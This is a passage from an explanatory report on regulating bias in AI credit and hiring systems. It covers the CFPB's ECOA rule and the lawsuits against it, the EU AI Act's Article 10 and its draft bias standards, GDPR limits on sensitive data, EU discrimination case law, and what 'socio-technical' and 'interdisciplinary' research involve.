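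Critics reply that Congress modelled the act on employment law, including the Supreme Court's 1971 decision accepting disparate impact. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, points to a Senate report that referred to that decision, and to the many times Congress amended the act without removing disparate impact. Regulators under both parties had accepted for decades that the act covers disparate impact. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and said that most opposed it.

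The history favours the critics, but the statute's wording gives the bureau a serious argument. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on that act's language about the consequences of an action. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no equally clear phrase. Elena Babinecz, a former CFPB fair lending official, said in American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* that the bureau had "a strong argument" given the current Supreme Court. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they could reject either the bureau's new interpretation or the Federal Reserve's from 1977.

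The rule affects the later steps of a lender's procedure most, because the bureau no longer recognises a duty to test for unequal effects or look for a less discriminatory model. Lenders still need to review their variables, since the rule bans neutral-looking criteria deliberately used as stand-ins for race. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change will matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit, because the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages.

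### Lawsuits and the remaining law

The first lawsuit came on 27 May in Washington. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two fair lending compliance companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies have a commercial interest, because lenders have less reason to pay for disparity tests if regulators stop asking for them.

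The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with the act, that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. They asked the court to cancel the rule but did not ask for it to be suspended in the meantime, so it took effect on schedule.

The civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the October lawsuit in Massachusetts. Rouzer reports that the lawsuit challenges all three parts of the rule. Rouzer's employer, NCLC, is helping to represent the plaintiffs, so its account of the law is also one side's argument in the case. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

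State law still gives many lenders a reason to test. California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders on the day the federal rule came out, reminding them that a credit decision with a disparate impact "may constitute an unlawful discriminatory practice". A national lender can't easily run one model for New York and another for states with weaker laws, so a few large states may influence its testing everywhere.

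State rules are also being challenged. In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued over New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same conflict between disparate impact and disparate treatment kept many lenders from using newer methods.

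Lenders may also keep their programmes in case the government changes. American Banker notes that claims can go back five years, so a future administration could examine loans made now. But the people Black and colleagues interviewed said exams motivated them more than the risk of being sued, and a possible exam several years away is a weaker motive than one due soon. State examiners could take over some of this role, but it's hard to judge how well from the study, which didn't include any state examiners.

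## Open-ended duties and technical standards in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that sell or use AI systems in Europe. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including most software for hiring, credit, education and welfare. Article 10 contains the main duty to look for bias but, unlike the US employment guidelines or the Meta settlement, gives no ratio or target. Companies must take "appropriate" measures against "possible" biases, and European committees are still writing the technical standards that will explain how to do this.

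Academic researchers are mostly free of these duties because the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 10 therefore influences academic research mainly through companies, which will need methods that satisfy it.

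The companies now have longer to find those methods. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which were to apply from August 2026. Hiring and credit systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

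### What Article 10 leaves a researcher to decide

Suppose a Dutch company trains a model on the past decisions of Dutch employers and sells it to employers in Portugal for shortlisting job applicants. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the Portuguese employers are deployers.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires an "examination in view of possible biases" that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Before writing any code, the company's researchers have to choose which groups to compare. EU law bans job discrimination by sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For ethnic origin, a Dutch team might compare people of Turkish, Moroccan and Surinamese descent with the majority. Employers in Portugal are more likely to receive applications from Roma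 people and people of Brazilian or Cape Verdean descent. A model could therefore pass every test the Dutch team runs without anyone having checked the groups most at risk in Portugal.

The researchers also need some idea of how a bias might arise. Part-time work is very common among Dutch women and much rarer in Portugal. If Dutch employers marked down part-timers, the model may have learned to do the same, which in the Netherlands would mainly hurt women. In Portugal it might mainly hurt people who couldn't find full-time work. Another clause requires the company to state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The records show whom employers hired, so using them to predict who would do a job well assumes that those employers chose well.

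The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people the system will assess. In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller listed nine meanings of "representative sampling", and two of them conflict here. Under one meaning, the dataset is a miniature of the population. If 2% of Portuguese applicants belong to a minority, a miniature of 2,000 people contains 40 minority applicants. If the model shortlists half of those 40, the margin of error on that rate is about 15 percentage points either way, so only a large disparity would be detectable. Under the other meaning, the dataset supports good estimates. The company could include 400 people from the minority, which would reduce the margin to about 5 points, but the dataset would no longer resemble the population.

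The article also requires datasets to reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the system, to the extent that its intended purpose requires. The provider defines that purpose, partly through its own sales material, so a company that advertises its model in Portugal would struggle to argue that Dutch data are enough. Dutch schools mark from 1 to 10 and Portuguese universities from 0 to 20, so a model trained to treat 10 as a perfect mark would overrate a Portuguese applicant who barely passed with a 10. The company would still have to decide whether to retrain the model on Portuguese records or only test it on them. The article allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements, which could support either choice.

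Finally, the company must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases". Suppose its tests find that the model shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women. The researchers have to decide whether that gap matters, and the answer depends on which metric they use. They could then drop part-time work from the model, adjust the scores, or advise employers not to use the model for certain jobs. Article 10 doesn't rank these remedies or set an acceptable gap.

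### From the Act to a test plan

EU product law has long handled such gaps with harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, a committee drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the legal duties the standard covers. It may choose another method, but must then show that the method meets the law. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, so if it had a clause on choosing groups or metrics, the Dutch company would add that clause to its test plan, and researchers would have a reason to improve whatever the clause names.

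JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for AI. Its quality management standard was the first to finish the process. National members initially rejected the draft in a consultation that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). After revisions, the standard was published in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and the Commission cited it in October.

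Work on bias standards is further behind. JTC 21 is writing one standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, and another on the quality of datasets, prEN 18284. In February it planned to submit both to the Commission by 15 June, but in July both were still under development. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the bias draft opened for public comment in October. Europe already has a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, based on an international one, but *Standardised bias?* points out that such documents are recommendations rather than standards. ETSI, a third European standards organisation, published 18 metrics for data quality in September, and tests of them on real datasets found gender bias (Markovic, 2026, *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*). The metrics may help companies examine their data,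 but following them gives no presumption of compliance.

According to Napolitano, the bias draft acknowledges that companies can't optimise all fairness metrics at once. It requires the provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and then choose and justify a metric for each risk. The provider also has to set its tolerances before testing and record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

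Fixing tolerances in advance improves on the practice of many US lenders, whose staff saw the alternatives before arguing about how much accuracy to give up, but the provider still chooses them. A companion draft on risk management also requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to BSI, the British standards body. The computer scientists who told Fahimi and colleagues that they hoped for standards may get a clear procedure that still leaves the hardest choices to the company.

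The draft sets up tests so that the provider has to show that a system is acceptable, which could matter more than the choice of metric. A conventional significance test instead assumes that there is no gap unless the data show otherwise. Suppose a provider tolerates gaps below 5 percentage points and tests its model on 400 men and 400 women. The model shortlists 30% of the men and 28% of the women. It passes a conventional test because the difference isn't significant. It fails the draft's test because, with so few people, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 7 points, so the provider hasn't shown that it is below 5. With 4,000 men and 4,000 women and the same rates, the upper limit falls below 4 points, and the model passes the draft's test.

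If the final standard works like this, a company can no longer benefit from testing too few people. That would correct a weakness of the four-fifths rule and of many published audits. It would also create demand for methods that get more information from small groups, such as Ferrara's tests.

The draft's scope is more worrying. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it "includes bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by what those companies specified for the system. But some of the worst biases may follow from the specification. Napolitano describes how Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. French and Dutch equality bodies found discrimination. Meta replied that its software is designed to reach the people most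 interested in an advert. A company with that aim could say it wanted this result, which might put the bias outside the draft's scope.

The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, though ETUC's summary of the scope omits that word. Even if the scope is read narrowly, the company could not claim the presumption of conformity for duties the standard doesn't cover, and discrimination law would still apply. But an engineer working through a checklist might never reach those duties.

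The wording of the standards may be hard to change soon. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if national members approve a draft AI standard at the consultation stage, the organisations can skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next version. They described this as exceptional and temporary. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

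### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing whether the model treats Roma applicants fairly requires knowing which applicants are Roma. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't on the list, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for. American lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses, but using this method in the EU probably wouldn't avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that the ban also covers information that reveals such a characteristic indirectly. Van Bekkum (2024) explains that before the AI Act, the ban prevented developers from collecting sensitive data to correct their systems.

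The exception in Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with a wider exception in a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Both the Dutch company and the Portuguese employers can therefore use it. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that deployers can also cause bias, and that lower-risk tools, such as those for scoring permit applications, can also exclude people. The new article permits this use of data but doesn't oblige anyone to test for bias.

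The safeguards are the same as before. A company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and record why. It has to limit reuse, control access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such processing should remain "strictly necessary". The final text uses those words.

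Of the safeguards, the ban on other parties receiving or accessing the data will probably affect researchers most. Suppose 50 Portuguese employers each have eight Roma applicants. No employer can learn much from eight people, but the Dutch company could learn a good deal from all 400. Read literally, the rule prevents the employers from sending their records to the Dutch company, and prevents a company from passing such records to a university. The university would need another basis in data protection law, such as the GDPR's provisions for research.

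The employers might instead send only totals, for example that they shortlisted three of their eight Roma applicants. Totals this small can still identify people, so the employers might need to add random noise, as Meta did, and the company would need to know how much the noise widens the margin of error. This is a well-defined problem for computer scientists, who would have had little reason to study it if the law had allowed companies to share the data.

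The deletion rule will also make it harder to monitor a bias than to find it once. If an employer's applicants change after two years, the company will want to repeat its test, but it may have deleted the records it needs for comparison. Some loss of research is acceptable because the rule protects people whose ethnic origin others could use against them, which is a serious concern in Europe.

### Why EU discrimination law has no formula

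Article 10 refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", so a researcher might look to that law for a threshold. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts a group at a "particular disadvantage" and the employer can't justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

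The Court of Justice has not said how large a disadvantage must be. A 1999 case concerned a British rule that workers needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought the gap didn't look large enough, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time, and left the decision to the British courts. The House of Lords then decided that the gap was large enough but that the government had justified the rule. A program that applied the four-fifths rule would have passed these figures without any check for persistence or justification.

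Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell studied this case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found that judges decide, case by case, which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, what evidence to accept and whether the employer has a good enough reason. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality" and argue that a system designer can't settle these questions in advance with one metric. They also think that judges' intuitions will often fail with algorithms, because nobody can see the pattern of disadvantage without statistics.

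They therefore propose a standard measure for courts to consider as evidence, conditional demographic disparity. It starts with the difference between a group's share of the rejected applicants and its share of the selected ones:

DD = P(woman | rejected) − P(woman | selected)

The measure then calculates this separately within categories that might explain the gap, such as the job people applied for, and takes an average weighted by the number of applicants in each category:

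CDD = Σ (nᵢ / n) × DDᵢ

Suppose a Portuguese employer uses the model for technical and office jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's share of rejected | Women's share of selected | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Office | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Both together | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 59% | 30% | 29 points |

Overall, the model selects women at a much lower rate than men. But within each type of job it selects them at the same rate, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because more women applied for office jobs, which had fewer places for each applicant.

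This is much more informative than a single ratio, and Amazon has added the measure to its bias-testing software. Choosing the categories is difficult, however. If the employer divides applicants by their history of part-time work, the gap between men and women may also disappear. But the Court of Justice has treated rules that disadvantage part-timers as possible discrimination against women since the 1980s, so dividing by part-time work could hide the gap a court would want to examine. Wachter and colleagues leave this choice to the courts, which is consistent with their argument but of limited help to a company that has to test its model soon.

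Ferrara's 2026 thesis includes CONDOR, a more flexible test for rankings that doesn't need the model's scoring formula. It removes whatever the applicants' other characteristics can explain from both the ranking and a trait such as sex, then checks whether the remainders are related. It can handle many characteristics at once, but the auditor still has to decide which are legitimate reasons to rank someone lower.

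A second objection is that correcting an unfair system may itself conflict with EU non-discrimination law. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), Hilde Weerts and colleagues compare fairness metrics and corrections with the reasoning of the Court of Justice, and argue in their subtitle that the law "is not a decision tree". In a 1995 case on positive action, the Court rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule from another German state because employers could make exceptions for individual men. Software that adds points to every woman's score to close a gap looks more like the Bremen rule.

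### Can a metric do the balancing?

Zehlike and colleagues, who include the law professor Philipp Hacker, accept that the law doesn't favour any one metric, but they are more hopeful. They argue that courts usually balance conflicting legal rights so that each is partly satisfied, and that an algorithm can do something similar with conflicting fairness criteria.

Their method first calculates the score each person would have if each criterion were met alone, then gives that person a weighted average of those scores. Suppose a woman in the middle of the women's ranking has a score of 0.50. Calibration would leave it at 0.50, while the two criteria that equalise average scores between groups would raise it to 0.60 and 0.56. If calibration gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, her new score is 0.54.

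Explicit weights have a clear advantage, because an employer or a judge can see the compromise and argue about it. Zehlike and colleagues also accept Wachter and colleagues' criticism that metrics based on past outcomes can perpetuate bias if those outcomes were unfair. They therefore limit where their method should apply. This limit could be important for the hiring model, because its past outcomes are the choices of Dutch employers.

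But they overstate their case in saying that companies often won't be able to use AI legally without such an algorithm. A court balances two interests in a particular dispute and gives reasons, whereas a set of weights applies the same compromise to thousands of applicants whom nobody has considered individually. The method also changes scores by group, so a man and a woman who started with the same score may end up with different ones. This raises the same issue as the Bremen case.

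The draft standard, as Napolitano describes it, handles the same conflict by having the provider pick one metric for each risk and defend the choice, whereas Zehlike and colleagues want a company to partly satisfy several metrics. Article 10 is compatible with both approaches, because each could be an "appropriate" measure. A single metric is easier to test and explain, but partly satisfying several is better when two groups have valid but conflicting complaints.

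### Biased data or biased decisions?

Readers of Article 10 also disagree about where the company must look for bias. The article is titled "Data and data governance", and van Bekkum describes its duty as evaluating datasets. The recital explaining it, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also refers to "possible biases in the data sets". On this reading, the Dutch company could count the groups in its records, look for errors in them and check whether the hiring decisions in them were biased.

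The draft standard also covers bias that comes from design choices in the algorithm, and it requires providers to test the system's output as well as its data. The company would then have to run the model on Portuguese applicants and compare the shortlists. Kristof Meding's *It's Complicated* (2025), a study of how the Act relates to fairness metrics and discrimination law, finds that the Act as a whole regulates both the input data of high-risk systems and the monitoring of their output. Meding considers these rules partly inconsistent and recommends more specific methods for testing and auditing.

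The broader reading fits Article 10's purpose better. Equally good models trained on the same data can select different people, so nobody can tell from the data alone whether a system will lead to discrimination. A balanced dataset also does not guarantee a fair model. But the narrower reading is closer to the article's wording, and a company that wants to do less could rely on it until a standard or a court decides otherwise.

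Even a test of a hiring model's output can miss unequal treatment. The model might mark women down for career breaks and up for language skills, so that it shortlists both sexes at the same rate. A woman with a career break and no second language would still lose out. One method in Ferrara's thesis tests for this by calculating how much each characteristic contributed to each applicant's score, then training a second model to predict the applicant's sex from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the hiring model is treating men and women differently, even if it shortlists them at the same rate.

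The draft recommends but doesn't require testing what happens after that, when employers read the shortlist and decide whom to interview. This is understandable, since the Dutch company may have no access to those decisions, but applicants are hired or rejected at this stage. Applicants have no right to know in advance which fairness metric the company chose, because the bias profile goes only to the authorities. Most providers of hiring software will assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. Napolitano adds that they can even declare a system not high-risk, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the city's audit law covers their tools.

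## What "socio-technical" and "interdisciplinary" work is taken to require

If a company tests only the shortlists its hiring software produces, critics would say it has failed to treat the system as "socio-technical". They might disagree about what it should have done instead, because the word has a long history and several meanings.

### From coal mines to AI policy

The word "socio-technical" comes from studies of British coal mining after the Second World War. Miners had worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel and paid by the weight of coal it dug. Large machines that needed many workers at once then replaced this arrangement. Output should have risen, but the miners disliked the change and work slowed down. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute, a research and consulting body, watched and interviewed the miners and found that the machines had broken up teams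 that gave them pride in their work and much of their social life. They concluded that they had to study the machinery and the miners' social life together, as one "socio-technical system".

Chen and Metcalf tell this story in their 2024 brief for policymakers, *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, to show that the idea was practical. The Tavistock researchers worked for a client who wanted the mine to run efficiently. The word "sociotechnical" didn't imply hostility to technology or a particular concern with justice.

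Management scholars and software designers took up the term "socio-technical" next. Researchers in science and technology studies, who examine how societies shape knowledge and machines, adopted it a little later and usually dropped the hyphen. Wiebe Bijker, for example, studied why some early bicycle designs survived and others didn't, and found that ideas about how women should behave had influenced the designs. Researchers in this tradition question the design of the technology itself, whereas the Tavistock researchers mainly wanted people and machines to work well together.

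### How agencies and companies use the word

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has given one of the fuller official accounts of a socio-technical approach. In NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) wrote that it considers the values and behaviour reflected in datasets, the people who interact with a system, and the organisational factors behind its design and use. They also included the question of "whether technology is even a solution to a given task or problem". According to the news site FedScoop, this was the first document in which NIST consistently treated AI systems as socio-technical.

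The description is broad enough to cover almost any research on AI and people. Schwartz and colleagues also list accuracy, privacy, safety and other qualities as "technical and socio-technical characteristics" without saying which are which. They acknowledged, however, that NIST had yet to develop guidelines for meeting socio-technical requirements.

A year later, NIST gave a shorter definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations. The framework describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature", meaning that social forces and human behaviour influence them. Risks can depend on who operates a system and in what setting. A bank could learn from this that its loan officers can affect a system's risks, but not what it should find out about them. According to a notice on NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a web page with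 an extract from the framework, a revised version is in progress.

The UK government used "socio-technical" in two ways within four months. In its fairness challenge of October 2023, it asked for "socio-technical" solutions to discrimination. In January 2024, it described its new AI Safety Institute as building the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to understand the risks of advanced AI.

Companies vary as much in what they mean by "sociotechnical." When OpenAI announced a team in 2023 to work on controlling superintelligent AI, it gave the team the machine-learning problems and said it was consulting interdisciplinary experts about related "sociotechnical" ones. This wording separates social problems from the engineers' main task. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by contrast, used the word that year for a plan to test what a system can do, how people interact with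 it and how it affects society.

Chen and Metcalf cite several of these documents. They found that policymakers and companies sometimes leave "socio-technical" undefined, as the White House did in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, or define it as "the interaction between technology and society", which they call accurate but banal. They also criticise technologists who use the word to dismiss social problems as somebody else's job. In their view, it refers to an empirical method for observing how a technology works in its setting, and isn't a synonym for "messy" or "ethical". Their brief gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't show how common each use is.

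Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, based mainly at Delft University of Technology, try to be more systematic in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (2025). They searched three academic databases in October 2024 and found 1,525 articles. They argue that the meanings of "sociotechnical" have become fragmented. Some scholars use it for the relationship between technology and the people involved, others for the relationship between technology and values, or technology and institutions.

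Mehrotra and colleagues also sort the articles by purpose. Instrumental use borrows the language to make a technical product look legitimate or compliant, for instance by adding a checklist at the end. Implementation-oriented work tries to change how people build AI, through participatory design or audits in real settings. Critical work questions who gains from a system and whose knowledge counts. These categories are helpful, but the team published its results while still screening articles and didn't report how many fell into each category. It cites only Chen and Metcalf's brief for its claim that the EU's AI Act has encouraged superficial use.

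### One credit-scoring project, four possible requests

Suppose a university team is helping a bank whose model scores personal loan applications. Loan officers see the score and make the final decision. A funder asks the team to make the project socio-technical, which could mean at least four things.

The funder may want the team to add context to the model. Suppose the model recommends approving 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B, an impact ratio of 1. In group A, the officers then approve 100 people the model would refuse and refuse 25 it would approve. In group B, they approve 25 it would refuse and refuse 100 it would approve. The bank therefore lends to 575 people in group A and 425 in group B, and the ratio falls to 0.74. Computer scientists could discover this from the bank's records and predict how another model would fare, although the records probably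 wouldn't show why the officers treat the groups differently.

The funder may instead mean that the team should consult users. The team would first have to decide who the users are. The loan officers use the software, but the results affect the applicants, and those the bank refused are the hardest to find. Officers may want a score they can explain quickly, while applicants may care more about correcting a mistake in their records.

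Studying the bank itself comes closest to what the Tavistock researchers did. A sociologist might find that officers earn bonuses for selling insurance along with loans, and so tend to overrule the model in favour of richer customers. The best remedy might then be to change the bonuses. Discovering this takes far longer than the several days that one professor's doctoral students spent on "short ethnographic studies". Fahimi's fieldwork at a credit-scoring company lasted about 15 months.

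Finally, the funder may want the team to ask whether the bank should use the model at all. The team would compare it with the officers' unaided decisions, a simple income rule, or smaller first loans for people with no credit history.

For a medium-sized bank, the rough requirements might be:

| Request | Staff | Data | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add context to the model | Two computer scientists, and a credit specialist for a few days | Scores, officers' decisions and repayments | 2–3 months | A revised model and a statement of its limits |
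| Consult users | An experienced interviewer and a charity that can reach refused applicants | Ten interviews with officers and three workshops with applicants | 6–9 months, including ethics approval | Requirements for explanations, appeals and the choice of metric |
| Study the bank | A sociologist with permission to work inside it | Field notes, interviews, bonus rules and officers' decisions | A year or more | An explanation of where disparities arise, and proposed changes to the bank's rules |
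| Ask whether to build it | An economist, a lawyer and a borrowers' organisation | Results of current lending and the cost of alternatives | 3–6 months, before the bank commits itself | A recommendation, possibly against the model |

Schwartz and colleagues' description covers all four requests. A computer science laboratory could start on the first request with its existing staff. The fourth may take less time than studying the bank, but it is useless if the bank has already signed a contract for the software.

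### The five traps

The best-known attempt to guide computer scientists through such choices is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Two of the five people who wrote it, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had also helped write Feldman and colleagues' formula for disparate impact. Selbst and colleagues criticize abstraction, the habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Abstraction makes software reusable, but they argue that fairness belongs to a whole system, such as a court or an employer's hiring process. They describe five traps that researchers can fall into when they ignore this.

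The framing trap is checking only part of the system that makes the decision. A vendor might guarantee that a tool's recommendations to courts will keep racial disparities below a certain level. That guarantee may fail if judges follow the tool only some of the time, just as the bank's ratio fell to 0.74. Selbst and colleagues recommend designing for people and machines together. Nobody can include everything, so they suggest starting with at least one technical element and one social element.

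In the portability trap, a team moves a tool to a setting it doesn't suit. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers hadn't considered how villagers might share a generator or how people paid for electricity. The remedy is for the team to describe who should use its software, for what and within what limits.

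Researchers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Dismissing an employee because of race is illegal, but dismissing the same person for another reason may be lawful. A formula based only on outcomes can't distinguish these dismissals. Selbst and colleagues give Feldman and colleagues' version of the four-fifths rule as an example, and Watkins and colleagues later made the same objection at length. They advise researchers to ask whose problem each definition solves and who had no say in it.

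The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how people behave. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians drew the machines into an existing struggle over authority. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it. A pilot study can reveal some of these reactions before a court adopts the tool.

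The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technology. Selbst and colleagues advise researchers to consider this trap first and the framing trap last. In their main example, a team considering a tool to predict which defendants will miss their court dates should start from the goal of reducing pretrial detention. It should compare the tool with current practice and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary, such as releasing most people charged with non-violent crimes. If a tool still looks best, or the law requires one, the team goes on to consider the other traps.

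Selbst and colleagues give researchers good questions in a sensible order, but little help in judging when they have done enough. For example, they say a new tool should affect its surroundings predictably, so that the problem it solves stays the same. Few teams could show that in advance, and a pilot in one court may reveal little about the tool's effects in another. They also don't specify how many judges to observe or what to do when defendants and victims want different things.

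They prefer close collaboration with experts in the field concerned, but accept that researchers who don't have the chance can instead model human behaviour or simply state the limits of their results. A doctoral student could therefore follow the advice by spending a year in a courthouse or by adding a paragraph to a paper.

Selbst and colleagues would probably reply that a fixed procedure would repeat the mistake they criticise, since each setting needs its own judgement. They are right about researchers who have the time and want to do the work well, but a funder comparing twenty proposals needs more definite criteria.

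### What "interdisciplinary" can mean

"Socio-technical" mainly describes what a project studies, and "interdisciplinary" describes who takes part, so a project can be one without being the other. For example, a sociologist can study a bank without collaborators, and a computer scientist can work with a statistician without studying a bank at all.

The least demanding form of interdisciplinary work is reading. A computer scientist on the credit project could spend two weeks reading about discrimination law before choosing a metric, at almost no cost. The team could also hire a lawyer for a few days to review the finished model. The lawyer may prevent an expensive mistake but will probably come too late to change the research question.

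In a larger project, a sociologist might interview refused applicants for a year while the computer scientists build the model, with each publishing in their own field. This requires another full salary, and the two pieces of research may never be combined.

In the most demanding version, the collaborators choose the research question together. They might decide that the model should predict who could repay if the bank allowed smaller monthly payments, rather than who will default on the usual terms. The bank would need to try the new terms on some borrowers, since its past records don't cover them. The team would also need several months together before settling on a plan, and a funder who lets it change the deliverables.

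De Troya et al. (2025) extend Selbst and colleagues' argument about abstraction to communication between disciplines. Even when they collaborate closely, experts simplify what they explain to people in another discipline, and may drop details that matter for understanding a social problem.

### Where the disciplines agree and disagree

In *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) asked experts and members of the public what fair AI requires. They did this for MAMMOth, an EU-funded project that is building software to detect and reduce bias. In 2023 they interviewed 29 experts: 17 from the social sciences, ten from computer science, one from both and one from law. They also ran six workshops, with a total attendance of 59, and collected 171 complete survey responses. The survey and workshops involved groups at risk of discrimination, including migrants, unemployed people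 and ethnic minorities.

Experts from both disciplines agreed that fairness depends on context, that it isn't only a technical problem and that the people affected should take part. These results count against the idea that computer scientists don't recognise social questions. However, Gibin and colleagues recruited them through project partners and the partners' contacts, so the study probably reached people already interested in working across disciplines.

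The interviews revealed three disagreements between computer scientists and social scientists that were harder to resolve. Computer scientists need definitions they can express mathematically, while social scientists doubt that fairness can be fully computed. Social scientists also try to show how complicated a problem is, whereas computer scientists simplify it so they can work on it. The third disagreement is about responsibility. Some interviewees said computer scientists commonly see unfairness as something that exists in the world and is outside an AI expert's job.

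The disciplines even use "bias" differently. A computer scientist usually means an imbalance that skews predictions, while a sociologist may mean the inequality that produced the data. Two people could agree to "remove bias" from the bank's model without realizing that one wants to correct the records and the other wants the bank to help reduce differences in wealth.

Members of the public had their own priorities. They wanted a human to make the final decision and a process flexible enough to consider personal circumstances. Gibin and colleagues report that the experts didn't mention flexibility, but this seems slightly overstated, because one expert had described workshops in which lenders wanted AI to be systematic while bank clients wanted it to be compassionate and to consider their history. But the public participants often overlooked robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working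 when conditions change, so asking people what they want can't replace technical testing.

The most useful part of the study for a credit project is its attempt to use public opinion to choose a metric. Computer scientists broke the usual measures into simple parts, and social scientists helped put these in plain language. People ranked what a lender should make equal between groups. They preferred that good borrowers in each group be equally likely to get loans, which is one of the two conditions of equalised odds. Equal selection rates mattered less to them, although Gibin and colleagues consider this the measure researchers have studied most.

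The method is promising, but participants could only rank four statistical measures that experts had already chosen. They couldn't choose a right of appeal, for example, or no model at all. They also weren't a representative sample, as Gibin and colleagues acknowledge. A bank could use the ranking as one reason to prefer a metric, but it would need to ask its own applicants too.

Gibin and colleagues conclude that fairer AI requires a shift in power from computer science to other disciplines, and from experts to the public. Several interviewees raised the issue of power, but the conclusion goes further than the data. Interviews and workshops can show that people have different priorities, but it would take a different kind of study to test whether giving the public more power would produce better lending decisions.

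### What each field leaves out

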